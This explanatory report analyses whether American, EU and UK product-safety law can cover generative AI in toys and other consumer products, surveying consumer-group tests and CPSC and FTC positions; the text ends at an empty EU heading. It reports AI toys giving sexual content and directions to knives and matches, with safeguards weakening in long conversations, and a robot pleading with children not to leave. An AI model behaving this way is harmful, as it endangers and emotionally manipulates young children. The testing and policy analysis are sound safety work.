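# Can product-safety law govern generative AI built into toys, food services and other consumer products?

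## How product-safety law works and what a language model adds to a product

Product-safety law determines whether a company may sell a type of consumer good and when the company must withdraw it. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, it deals mostly with physical harm, such as choking, poisoning, burns and electric shock. The laws, their technical standards and the agencies that enforce both make up a product-safety regime. A country usually has several regimes, such as separate ones for toys, food and electrical goods. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is the agency for toys and most household goods.

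Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, makers and retailers have been building the same kind of technology into goods that these regimes already covered. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that generates new text in reply to what a user types or says. Such models are foundation models, which a developer trains for general use and many companies then build into their own products. (EU law calls them general-purpose AI models.) A generative AI feature is a product function that uses such a model to produce new speech, text or images. Toys are the clearest example, and toy-safety law was not designed for products that compose their own sentences. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the annual toy-safety survey by the American consumer group PIRG, counted over 1,500 AI toy companies in China alone and noted that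 OpenAI had announced a partnership with Mattel, which makes Barbie.

### An ordinary teddy bear

A plain stuffed bear sold in the United States is regulated as a toy, which the CPSC defines as any object that a company designs, manufactures or markets as a plaything for children under 14. The definition has many exclusions, including bicycles, kites and most sporting goods. As a toy, the bear must meet ASTM F963, a safety standard that the private body ASTM International writes and that Congress made mandatory in 2008.

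The standard is organized by hazard, and a firm has to work out which of its roughly forty sections apply to its product. The bear's seams must not rip during testing, and its eyes and nose must not come loose as parts small enough to choke on. Murray and colleagues give the lead limits as 100 parts per million in the toy and 90 in any paint. Some checks take place both before and after "use-and-abuse" tests, which imitate the way children drop, twist and pull at their toys. If the bear plays a tune, it must also meet the section on sound-producing toys, which is meant to prevent hearing damage. The CPSC's guidance covers the standard section by section, and no section concerns the meaning of the sounds a toy makes.

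Before the bear goes on sale, a laboratory accepted by the CPSC tests samples of it. CPSC's *ASTM F 963 Chart* lists which requirements need this outside testing, including those for seams, stuffing and small objects but not those for labels and instructions. After testing, the manufacturer or importer issues a Children's Product Certificate naming the rules that the bear meets. Testing and certification cover toys for children 12 and under, and very small producers can get some relief from the outside testing. CPSC's *Business Desktop Reference Guide* (2023) also lists periodic testing and tracking information among the duties for children's products.

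Sampling works because toy bears from the same production line are much alike. If the seams hold on a dozen of them, they will very probably hold on the other ten thousand, and they will be the same seams next year. This constancy also underlies the rules on which standard applies, since the version of ASTM F963 that a toy must meet depends on its date of manufacture.

Some dangerous toys get through anyway and are found in several ways, including through hospitals and ports. Murray and colleagues estimate 150,000 or more toy-related deaths and injuries a year in American emergency rooms among children 14 and under. At ports, the CPSC works with customs officers. It issued 498 notices of violation for toys in the first half of 2025, and 65 of the shipments had too much lead.

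A withdrawal stops further sale of a product, while a recall also covers the products people already have at home. In October 2025, In Motion Design recalled about 98,350 surprise eggs because the toy airplane inside contained lead above the federal limit. Virtually all recalls are voluntary, since the CPSC has no automatic power to order one, and PIRG's shoppers were again able to buy recalled toys in 2025, although selling them is illegal. Enforcement is therefore incomplete even for ordinary toys, and any judgement of how well the law handles AI should start from that baseline.

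The European Union and the United Kingdom follow much the same steps with different institutions. In the EU, the maker carries out a conformity assessment to show before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. A maker who follows a harmonised standard (a European technical standard listed in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to comply. In some cases an independent organisation called a notified body must take part in the assessment. The UK inherited this model for toys and has kept most of it.

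### One question, from the child to the toy and back

A stuffed bear fitted with a microphone, a speaker and a Wi-Fi chip is still a stuffed toy, now with a battery, so all of the above still applies. Following a single question through the product helps show what else has been added. FoloToy, whose talking bear Kumma ships from China, describes the steps involved unusually openly in its technical documentation, *Using Your Own API*.

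The toy's microphone first picks up the child's speech. Of the toys that Murray and colleagues examined, one records only while the child holds down a button, another starts at a wake word and continues for ten seconds after the speaker stops, and a third listens all the time. The bear then streams the audio over the internet to a server, which passes it to a speech-to-text service. FoloToy's can come from OpenAI, Microsoft or Alibaba, among others. Errors in the transcript can lead the model to answer a question the child didn't ask. Children's developing speech and changing voices make it harder to build reliable recognition software, according to *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children* (2025).

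Next the server puts together a request to the foundation model, and the child's words are only a small part of it. The maker's prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language, comes before them. FoloToy's *Role Configuration* gives a sample prompt for a lively "Companion Bunny" that instructs the model to praise the child often, use language a five-year-old can follow and ask for the child's opinion in every reply. The sample has no instruction about subjects to avoid, but it is a template, and a finished product may well have more instructions. The same file sets how many earlier exchanges are sent with each request (the default is none) and a number called the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. In the research toy described in *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), the software puts an administrative directive first and a safety directive second, before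 the toy's character and everything else. It also adds the twelve latest messages and a running summary of the earlier conversation.

The request now goes to the model developer, the company that trained the foundation model and supplies access to it. FoloToy lists OpenAI, Google's Gemini and the Chinese firm Moonshot among its suppliers. The model generates a reply, a text-to-speech service turns the reply into audio, and the bear plays it.

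The maker can add filters along the way, though how easily depends on the design. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, recommends a chain of separate stages to anyone who wants to inspect the text or run policy checks before the product speaks. It also offers the option of a single model that takes in and produces speech, but a toy maker who picks that option probably loses the most convenient place to stop a bad sentence. Instructions, filters and training methods meant to keep a model from producing unwanted output are called guardrails.

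Control over the conversation is therefore split between several companies. The product maker, which sells the finished toy under its own name, controls the body, the microphone, the prompt, the choice of suppliers and any filters it adds. The speech services control the transcript and the voice. The model developer controls the model's training, updates and access. In November 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access one day after PIRG published its findings on Kumma, and FoloToy temporarily took the bear off sale, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025). Buyers can also change the model. Kumma runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner can select another model on a web page, and FoloToy's documentation explains how owners can connect a toy to their own model.

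### Hello Barbie

Toys that listen and reply are older than today's language models. In November 2015 Mattel began to sell Hello Barbie, a $75 doll for children aged six and up, which worked in much the same way as a toy with a language model. A child held down the doll's belt buckle and spoke, and the recording went by Wi-Fi to the servers of ToyTalk, a San Francisco company, where software turned it into text. Unlike a language model, which generates its replies, the software then chose one from about 8,000 lines that writers had composed and actors had recorded.

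In *Barbie Wants to Get to Know Your Child*, a magazine article that the Irish Examiner reprinted as *Now I have a brain*, Vlahos (2015) describes watching the writers script Barbie's conversations. For each of Barbie's lines, they listed the words a child was likely to answer with, and the conversation branched depending on the answer. If Barbie asked how the child was, "good" or "fine" led to one reply and "bad" to another. A question about favourite music had nearly 200 possible answers ready. If the software failed to recognise the answer, Barbie said something like "Really? No way!" The writers also prepared replies for sensitive topics, so a child who mentioned bullying would hear that this was something to discuss with a grown-up.

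Anyone could therefore check what the doll would say. TechRepublic's *Wi-Fi-enabled 'Hello Barbie' records conversations with kids* linked to more than 260 pages of its dialogue on the day it went on sale. The lines sat on a server and Mattel planned to keep adding more (IEEE Transmitter, 2015), so a parent who had read every page might have been out of date within weeks. Still, a person had written every addition and could be held responsible for it. Mattel eventually dropped the doll after a backlash over hacking and privacy.

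Barbie's writers gave the doll only lines they thought suitable. A foundation model, by contrast, starts with a vast amount of text from the internet, much of it unsuitable for a small child, as noted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a toy bill, *SB 867* (2026). The toy maker has to hold the unsuitable part back.

### What changes when the script goes

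Without a script, a toy's output is not fixed. Murray and colleagues found that their toys did not always give the same answer to the same question, so they presented their results as a sample. This undermines any conclusion about ten thousand bears drawn from testing a dozen, because one harmless reply is weak evidence that later replies will be harmless. A laboratory could still put thousands of questions to a toy and measure how often the replies go wrong, but somebody would first have to decide which questions to ask, how long the conversations should be and what failure rate is tolerable. ASTM F963 does not specify any of these.

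Test questions for an AI toy would have to include rude ones. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) gave three AI toys to eight children aged 6 to 11. When the conversation broke down, the children mostly tested and provoked the toy rather than putting it aside. The sample is tiny, but the finding fits what toy laboratories have long assumed when testing seams, that rough treatment is part of normal use.

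The hazard may also lie in what the product says. In PIRG's 2026 tests, a stuffed panda gave researchers a list of places around the house to find knives, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Testing its seams or battery could not have revealed this. Harm of this kind depends on what a child understands and then does. Some of it, such as harm from sexual talk, may never lead to an emergency room visit, so injury counts will not include it.

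In 1992, Mattel's Teen Talk Barbie included the line "Math class is tough". After the American Association of University Women called for a recall, Mattel apologised and deleted the line from the chip. A toy that uses a language model has no stored line to delete, so its maker can only adjust a prompt or a filter and test again.

Finally, the product maker does not control the model. A toy maker can specify and test a battery from an outside supplier, and the battery then stays as it was. The developer of a foundation model trains it for everybody at once and can change it later. Pendley (2026), in the opinion piece *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, warns that a bear bought in November may change by February. The date of manufacture, which fixes the rules for a plain toy, is therefore a poor guide to what an AI toy will say. The toy maker and the model developer may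 also have little contact. Da Costa, in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, reports that major AI companies ask a toy developer for only an email address and a credit card. Outsiders may not learn which model a toy uses. For one company's toys, Murray and colleagues could find only a list in the fine print of firms that might receive a child's data, including OpenAI and Perplexity.

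### Three products, and what it means to absorb a feature

How much these changes matter depends on the product. An AI teddy bear raises the hardest problems with speech, because it is made for conversation and its user may be three years old. But an existing legal regime clearly covers it.

A recipe assistant in a supermarket app is software with no physical form. The customer lists some leftovers and perhaps an allergy, and the assistant suggests a dinner. Food law governs what the supermarket sells, but a recipe is not food, and any injury happens later, in the customer's kitchen, from undercooked chicken or a nut that the assistant failed to exclude. The first doubt is therefore whether product-safety law covers the assistant at all.

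A smart kitchen appliance, such as an oven that takes spoken questions, falls somewhere between the two. If the model only advises on roasting times, the risk resembles that of the recipe. If the model can also set the temperature or switch the oven on, a bad output can heat the oven without a person acting on it, so the old physical hazards have a new cause.

Some existing law applies in all three cases, but that does not settle whether it deals adequately with the AI feature. An AI bear can have an accurate certificate under ASTM F963, having passed every seam and battery test, even though nobody has examined its conversation. By a more demanding test, a regime absorbs a generative AI feature only if each of its steps works for the feature as it does for the plain product. The regime's scope must include the harm that the feature can cause. Its standard must contain a requirement that a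 laboratory can check, and the result must hold for the product that customers take home, including after the model changes. The duty to fix a fault must fall on a company that can fix it. Reports of harm must reach somebody who recognises them as a safety problem, and a withdrawal or recall must end the danger.

Absorption in this sense is a matter of degree, and the rules can change to achieve it. A new section in a toy standard could be enough to fix one step. A regime can also succeed at one step and fail at another. For example, an agency might have clear authority over a talking oven but no test for it, or a good test for a recipe assistant but no authority to require that test.

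## What tests of AI toys have found

Most of the evidence on how AI toys behave comes from adults who bought a few, talked to them and wrote down the replies. Consumer groups and journalists have done nearly all of this testing since late 2025. Their tests can show that a toy produces bad replies, but not that a child has heard one in ordinary play or been harmed by one. There is much less evidence on those two points.

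### PIRG's first test

Murray and colleagues give the fullest account. For PIRG's November 2025 survey they bought four toys, but one, a small plastic robot, could not stay online long enough for a proper test. They tested the other three. Kumma is FoloToy's teddy bear. Curio's Grok, unrelated to the AI model of that name, is a stuffed rocket for ages 3 to 12. Miko 3 is a small wheeled robot with a screen for a face, for ages 5 to 10. Only adult researchers talked to the toys. They set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma has no age setting.

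Some of their questions were about dangerous household objects: guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. Grok refused to answer most of these, but suggested a kitchen drawer for plastic bags. Miko 3 gave locations for plastic bags and matches. Kumma gave locations for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes advising the user to ask an adult. Kumma gave its most detailed answer after the researchers switched it from its default model to one from the French company Mistral. The bear explained step by step how to strike a match, in the tone of a children's television presenter, then warned against playing with matches.

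A young child could easily ask any of these questions, so the prompts were not especially leading. Some answers add more danger than others. A five-year-old probably already knows where the family keeps its knives, but explaining how to light a match teaches the child a new skill.

The team also asked the toys about sex, drugs and violence. Early in a conversation, all three tended to dodge the question or send the user to a grown-up. When asked about cocaine, Kumma said the drug was harmful and changed the subject, an answer many parents would accept.

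The toys differed more in conversations that lasted from ten minutes to an hour. Miko 3 retained almost nothing from one question to the next, which made it a duller companion but also harder to steer into unsuitable topics. Grok mostly kept to its limits. It would talk about the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology, but when a researcher asked about having weapons, it returned to make-believe. Kumma's limits failed in one conversation when a researcher moved from the cartoon *Peppa Pig* to dating and then mentioned "kink". The bear explained the term, listed varieties and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other conversations it described sexual positions and, without the researcher raising the subject, role-play between teachers and students and between parents and children.

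OpenAI had acknowledged this weakness in August 2025, writing that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. A toy that sends earlier exchanges with each new question gives the model a growing amount of text that has already drifted from the maker's instructions. Miko 3 may have avoided this problem because of its poor memory.

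Murray and colleagues largely accept the objection that no small child talks like this, and call it unlikely that a child would ask such questions in the same way. They worry that a child might use one unsuitable word and that Kumma would then build on it. This concern seems reasonable, since much of the escalation came from Kumma's replies, which is a defect whoever is speaking. But the researcher in the worst conversation kept returning to the subject, and few young children would do that for long.

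The published results don't show how often any of this happened. The tables describe each toy's behavior only in phrases such as "Usually redirected to a parent", so a reader can't tell whether Kumma's explicit conversations were typical of its long sessions or the worst examples.

### Retests and newer toys

The National (2025) reported that FoloToy changed Kumma after an internal safety audit. The bear no longer explained matches or kink when PIRG tested it again in December 2025, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. By then PIRG had found that a plastic bunny from the company Alilo gave sexually explicit answers. Alilo announced a rigorous review.

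According to Daily Voice, two of the seven toys PIRG tested for its November 2026 survey failed badly: the Alilo bunny and a $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs. Both gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items, and their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. The panda also explained how to light a match. The bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, told researchers where to find batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags, and PIRG concluded that Alilo's fix had been insufficient. Kumma, the worst performer a year earlier, now cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long.

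Kumma went from failing to passing within a year, possibly through software changes alone, so a test result applies only to the version of the toy that was tested. The passes also deserve less confidence than the failures, because FoloToy knew which subjects PIRG had asked about and could have tuned its filters to them.

NBC News found other kinds of failure when it tested AI toys, including Pixie-Paw, a plush cat that its maker, Contixo, advertised for safe role-play with children from the age of three. Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, reports that the cat described the Rohingya genocide and the Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners in graphic detail and defined gang rape. The quoted answers read like encyclopedia entries and would pass a check for accuracy, but they are unsuitable for three-year-olds. Other toys it tested switched from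 English to Mandarin without warning or struggled to spell "apple", which is poor quality but hardly a safety problem.

Some AI toys' replies direct children to hazards that toy law already covers. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) describes a toy yeti from Ebloma that guided children to batteries and plastic bags. Button batteries can kill a child who swallows one, and the CPSC announces recalls of toys whose battery compartments open without a tool. A toy could have a secure battery compartment and still direct a child to loose batteries in a drawer.

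### Tests in Britain, and what the microphone adds

In Britain the campaign group Alliance 4 Children tested a plush bunny that Amazon and eBay were selling for children aged three and up. The seller advertised that it could converse in 66 languages and copy a parent's voice. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, reports that when an adult spoke to the bunny as a young child would, it gave sexual responses, including a suggestion that the child could consent to touching for pleasure. This test is harder to dismiss than PIRG's conversation about kink because the speaker did not need to steer the toy with adult vocabulary.

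Retelling has made some of these results sound closer to real life than they were. Three weeks later, Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*, wrote of "a young child's innocent questions", although the speaker had been an adult. The headline of the same article has a toy repeating a request for a child to jump off a balcony, a request that came from a tester. Repeating whatever a user says is a fault in a toy, because an older child could exploit it to frighten a younger one, but it is a different fault from coming up with the idea. The campaigners also counted at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing, which does not mean that the toys had failed a test.

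In a BBC test in November 2026, a reporter asked a talking teddy for children as young as three how babies are made, and it replied, "I can't help with killing you." Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, describes this as a self-harm crisis reply and adds that nobody could find out who makes the toy. TechRadar's *Would you buy your kids an AI teddy bear?* attributes the answer to an apparent mishearing. If that explanation is correct, the guardrail worked as its designers intended, but in response to words nobody had said.

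Murray and colleagues had found a milder problem with Miko 3, which sometimes registered its wake phrase, "Hey Miko", as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and then talked about the game. This happened to several researchers with the age set to five, and to one of them even after he had trained the robot to recognise his voice.

Testers would miss errors like these if they typed questions straight into the underlying model. The usual criticism of adult testers is that they make a toy look worse than it would in a playroom by pushing it towards sex or drugs, and they probably do. But speech software copes better with adults' clear speech than with children's, so a test with adult voices may understate how often a toy answers the wrong question.

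### How often do the toys fail?

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, is the only tester covered here that reported a failure rate. Its *AI Toys* (2026) covers three talking toys, Miko 3, Grem and Bondu, which reviewers tested through accounts set to ages 6 to 13. They judged 27% of the outputs unsuitable for children, including content about drugs, sex and risky activities, and rated the overall risk of AI toys "unacceptable".

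The 27% figure is the share of bad replies to questions that the reviewers chose. Reviewers looking for problems ask about drugs far more often than a seven-year-old does, so the chance that a child's next question gets an unsuitable answer is presumably much lower. The figure also depends on where the reviewers drew the line, since a frank answer about alcohol might suit a child of 13 but not one of six.

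Miko 3 shows how little the assessments have in common. It was among the better toys in PIRG's first test, and it was one of the three toys behind Common Sense Media's 27% figure. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports its maker's claim that the robot outperforms leading general-purpose models on the company's internal child-safety benchmarks. These assessments could all be accurate, because they did not share a set of questions or a way of scoring the answers.

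A rough calculation shows why testers ask leading questions. Suppose a toy gives a seriously bad reply to one ordinary question in 1,000, and that each reply is independent of the others. A tester who asks 100 ordinary questions then has about a 90% chance of hearing nothing wrong (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). A child who asks 50 questions a day would hear a bad reply about every 20 days, and 10,000 such children would hear about 500 a day in total. Leading questions find rare failures much faster, but testers learn little from them about how often those failures occur in normal play.

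Testers have also tried only a small part of the market, and they did not pick toys at random. PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, while a coalition of child-safety groups found more than 50 on Amazon's American site alone, priced from $29 to $499. New products can appear faster than anyone can buy and test them. Da Costa reports that in March 2026 PIRG identified over 20 toys running on ChatGPT and built its own simulated teddy-bear chatbots on three major platforms in under 15 minutes.

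### Saying goodbye

In 2025 Murray and colleagues tested how AI toys responded when told that the user had to leave. Kumma accepted this and reminded them that it would be there whenever they wanted to talk. Grok sometimes responded similarly, but at other times it said "Oh, no. Bummer" and suggested another activity. When a researcher asked Miko 3 how it would feel if the user left, it said it would be very sad. When a researcher wanted to go and play with friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video. The team could not tell whether the company had designed Miko 3 to draw children back in this way.

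Miko 3 also offered a daily bonus of "gems" for stickers and sometimes suggested activities that required a subscription. The company sold it as a child's "new best friend". By November 2026, Giella reports, the robot was less likely to protest when researchers ended a conversation, and its owner could switch the chatbot off entirely.

These findings are more likely to reflect ordinary use than the explicit conversations are, because any child who owns a Miko 3 will stop playing with it at some point. It is much less clear whether the toy's protests matter to a child. A sad robot might only delay bedtime, or it might teach a four-year-old that leaving a friend is unkind. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told a Senate committee that bots which interfere with the bond between young children and their caregivers have "unknown, but likely damaging consequences". This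 is an expert's judgement, and nobody has yet measured the risk in these toys.

### Recordings, cameras and unsecured connections

An AI toy puts a child's privacy at risk as soon as it is in use, because it must send the child's words outside the house to get an answer. The PIRG team were talking among themselves when Grok, the toy rocket, joined in, which is how they learned that it listens all the time. In 2026 PIRG found that a robotic pet, the Ropet Kamomo, also listens constantly. The Ropet took unexpected photographs of a researcher, even in a "Minor Mode" that its maker says prevents new photographs.

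The companies handle children's data differently. Curio says it deletes audio promptly and stores transcripts for 90 days so that parents can read them. Miko's policy allows it to keep biometric data, such as face scans, for up to three years. Unlike Curio's, it does not name the firms that may receive a child's information. The team found no policy for Kumma. To set up the bear, they had to join its unsecured wireless hotspot, and Windows warned them that other people might see what they sent.

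Such a weakness could let a stranger listen in or read a child's conversations, but PIRG's tests did not find that anyone had done so. The hotspot is a conventional security flaw that an engineer can check for once and the maker can fix permanently, unlike a tendency to drift in long conversations. The transcripts are a newer problem, because a toy that presents itself as a friend invites a child to confide in it, and a leak from its servers would reveal more than a leak of names and addresses.

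Parental controls did not always work either. The parents' app for Miko 3 reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the team had used the robot for over an hour. The daily time limit that came with a paid subscription applied to part of the phone app and had no effect on the robot.

### Children at play

Few studies have looked at children using AI toys, and those studies are small. The eight children whom Dangol and colleagues watched did provoke their toys, so some hostile prompting in tests is realistic. But all eight were six or older, and many AI toys are made for younger children.

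The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes focus groups in which participants worried about safeguarding and cost, and some feared that AI toys could widen the digital divide. Jenny Gibson, a co-author, said that distrust of technology companies came up repeatedly. The researchers recommend limiting how far a toy may encourage children to befriend it or confide in it, and they urge manufacturers to test toys with children before release. Focus groups can reveal what adults fear and want, but they can't show how a toy affects a child.

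One family tried AI toys for a week after the BBC's test and reported no worrying remarks, according to News Made Clear's *AI toy gives unexpected self-harm response in BBC test* (2026). If bad replies were rare, a week without one would be likely, so the family's experience would tell a parent little about the following month.

### From a bad reply to a harmed child

Many children seem to have AI toys. Miko claims to have sold more than 700,000 units, according to *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys*, though sales figures don't measure how many children still talk to their robot. BSI, the British standards body, surveyed parents in May 2026 and found that half of their children had AI toys. That is surprisingly high for such a new product, and parents may have counted any gadget that talks. Only 46% of the parents believed their child could tell a human from an AI, and 43% thought their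 child could judge whether a chatbot's information was accurate. If the parents are right, many children will accept wrong or unsuitable answers without question.

None of these findings establishes that an AI toy has injured anyone, and the CPSC has said it knows of no such injuries. The most serious cases in the debate involve other products. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of a bill to pause sales of AI toys, describes the deaths of two boys aged 14 and 16 who had confided in chatbots. Neither chatbot was in a toy, and the committee's evidence on toys comes from PIRG's 2025 tests. The deaths are a reason to take long, intimate conversations between minors and chatbots seriously, but they are weak evidence about a six-year-old with an AI toy, who uses the product differently and often with a parent nearby.

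The benefits are about as uncertain. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot improved results in elementary-school classes for English learners, but they add that researchers see a need for systems built for particular educational goals, unlike the general-purpose chatbots in today's toys.

Some toy makers already hold records that could show how often children hear harmful replies. Curio's stored transcripts, for example, cover up to 90 days of children's conversations. If parents consented, an independent researcher could draw a random sample from such records, have a panel of parents and child psychologists judge which replies were harmful, and publish how often they occurred in ordinary play.

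## Which harms consumer-safety agencies may act on

Testers have recorded replies that include directions to the knife drawer, explanations of sexual practices and pleas to keep playing. A safety agency can act on such a reply only if its law covers both the thing that produced the reply and the kind of harm that might follow. American, European and British laws use similar words, such as "product", "health" and "injury", but officials and legislators have given them quite different meanings.

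### What counts as a product and an injury in American law

The CPSC's main powers come from the U.S. *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972). The Act covers consumer products, meaning "any article, or component part thereof", that a company produces or distributes for people to use at home, at school, in recreation or otherwise. It excludes food, drugs, cosmetics, cars and tobacco, among other products. The product must pose a "risk of injury", which the Act defines as "a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness".

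The word "software" does not appear in the first definition, and the word "physical" does not appear in the second.

In everyday English, an article is something a person can pick up. A program stored on a chip inside a toy bear is easy to treat as a component part because the buyer takes it home and the bear does not work without it. The foundation model is harder to classify because it runs on the servers of a company the buyer may never have heard of and answers requests from thousands of other products at the same time. A lawyer could call it a component because the toy cannot reply without it, but by that reasoning the family's Wi-Fi would be a component too.

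Whether the AI model is an "article" may matter less for a toy, because the toy is an article and its design includes the maker's decision to connect it to a particular model. The CPSC can therefore act against the toy without classifying the model. The classification matters more if the agency wants the model developer to act. It also matters for a supermarket's recipe assistant, which has no article of its own and runs on a phone that works as its manufacturer intended. To reach the assistant, the CPSC would have to argue that a download is an article, and the definition, written in 1972, offers little support for that.

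*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products*, a report CPSC staff wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, proposed a framework for evaluating the technology and a program to identify its hazards. According to a notice on the front page, the Commission had neither reviewed nor accepted the report.

### The CPSC's position in 2026

On 15 January 2026 three senators, Maria Cantwell, Amy Klobuchar and Ed Markey, wrote to Peter Feldman, the CPSC's Acting Chairman and then its only commissioner. Their letter appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*. They asked what the agency had done to make AI toys safe for young children, how many were in circulation, what independent testing they went through, and what further authority the agency needed from Congress. Their concerns included matches and knives, as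 well as sexual conversation, stunted creativity and damage to children's understanding of healthy relationships.

Feldman replied on 13 February. According to a summary by Retail Consumer Products Law (2026), a legal news site, he wrote that the agency's mission had traditionally concerned reasonably foreseeable risks of physical injury. He said the agency was neither equipped nor authorized to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm, and that any move to do so would be a novel expansion beyond the authority Congress had granted.

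Three days later, Feldman (2026) set out the position publicly in *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, a speech to the industry's Toy Fair. He said that the CPSC "is not a content regulator". He again excluded mental harm, and also excluded "physical harm that is not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation". Within those limits, he claimed "clear and sufficient statutory authority" over toys, including toys with AI. He looked to industry to write standards that fit this reading of the law, and reminded manufacturers that they must report harm to the agency.

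Feldman added that the CPSC's injury surveillance and incident data contained no evidence that AI in toys had injured a child. This is fairly reassuring about batteries and loose parts, because a parent or doctor can see that the toy was involved, but it is weak evidence about the safety of what toys say. The agency's surveillance system draws on emergency-room records. If a child burned a hand after a toy explained how to strike a match, the injury would probably be recorded as a match burn, with no record of the toy unless somebody mentioned the conversation.

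### Is talking part of a talking toy's operation?

If a five-year-old followed the step-by-step explanation that Kumma once gave PIRG's researchers and was burned, the injury would be physical, so Feldman's exclusion of mental harm would not apply. The CPSC's authority would then depend on whether the toy's "physical characteristics or operation" proximately caused the burn. A proximate cause is one close enough to the harm for the law to attach responsibility to it, and someone else's independent choice can break the connection. Feldman's phrase is also ambiguous. If "physical" describes only "characteristics", "operation" could include everything the toy does. If it describes both words, the phrase covers only things like heat, electric current and moving parts.

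One argument for including speech is that talking is a talking bear's main function, and buyers would return a silent one as broken. The CPSC's rule on defects also supports including speech. Under the rule, as given in LegalFix's *Section 1115.4*, a design defect may exist when a risk of injury results from "the operation or use of the product", without the word "physical", and a defect can also lie in a product's contents, warnings or instructions. The Act's stated purpose is similarly loose, since it refers to risks "associated with" consumer products, a weaker link than proximate cause.

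There is also a precedent for recalling a product whose only hazard was its content. In January 2010 the publisher Oxmoor House recalled about 951,000 home-improvement books, some of which had been on sale since 1975. CPSC's *Home Improvement Books Recalled by Oxmoor House Due to Faulty Wiring Instructions* (2010) attributes the recall to errors in the diagrams and instructions that could lead readers to wire their homes wrongly and cause a shock or a fire. Nobody had reported an injury. In October of that year the CPSC announced the recall of about 540,000 more books. A reader could be hurt only by working on wires that another company had made, which is much like the path from the toy's explanation to the burned hand. If anything, the case for acting on the toy is stronger, because a five-year-old is far less likely than an adult to notice bad advice.

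The precedent has weaknesses. The recall was voluntary, so no court had to decide whether the CPSC could have ordered it. People bought the books to follow the instructions, which makes a wrong diagram much like a fault in an assembly leaflet, but people don't buy a toy bear to learn about matches. The wiring instructions were also wrong, while Kumma's account of how to strike a match may have been accurate and a problem only because of the listener's age. To call the reply a defect, the CPSC would have to decide which true statements are unsuitable for which children, and this is what Feldman means by regulating content.

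Such a power would also be hard to limit, since a picture book or a television may show a child how to light a fire too. A federal rule that restricted the subjects a toy could talk about would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to regulate speech. American courts have only begun to consider how far that protection extends to a chatbot's output.

These objections are stronger against a general power over what toys say than against a narrow one. An agency could regulate only replies that direct a young child to a physically dangerous object or explain how to use it, and leave replies about history, politics and manners alone. For those dangerous replies, the wider reading of "operation" is better, given the wording of the Act and the book recall. Toy law already takes account of children's foreseeable behavior, so a child's decision to try the match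 is unlikely to count as an independent choice that breaks the chain of causation.

The Act's text provides much weaker grounds for acting on sexual talk or emotional pressure. Its definition of "illness" does not rule out mental illness, but the Act requires the illness to be serious or frequent, and no study has linked AI toys to serious or frequent mental illness. Both the agency's long practice and the current evidence support Feldman on this point.

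### How settled the American position is

The letter and the speech are not regulations, and they came from a Commission with one member. Three commissioners had lost their posts in 2025 and a fourth had resigned, according to Sidley's *Product Liability Update* (2026). Karen Sessions took office on 19 August 2026 and Brien Lorenze on 8 September, which restored the quorum, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). The announcement does not mention AI toys, and Feldman remained Acting Chairman. His term was due to expire in October 2026, but U.S. law allows commissioners to stay for up to a year after their terms end if no successor has taken office.

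A later majority could therefore adopt the wider reading without a new law. Feldman's reasons were partly about policy, since he presented the approach as consistent with the administration's wish to promote AI and avoid unnecessary regulation. But a company could sue over a changed reading, and a judge would then decide what the Act means without deferring to the agency, because the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on ambiguous statutes in 2024.

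The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection and children's privacy law. On 12 March 2026 Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand asked its chairman to act against unfair or deceptive marketing of AI toys, including by seeking preliminary injunctions. Their letter (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026) quotes sellers who advertise "a safe, gentle friend" or promise "academic tutoring" with little evidence.

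The FTC can act against deceptive advertising whether or not anyone is physically injured. If a company advertises a toy as safe for three-year-olds and the toy describes sexual positions, the advertisement is false whatever the effect on the child. Unfairness is harder to prove. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits, and the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness ordinarily excludes emotional harm. The FTC would therefore have a much weaker case against a maker that made no claims about safety or education. Neither deception law nor unfairness law requires anyone to check a toy before it goes on sale.

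### Mental health in EU law

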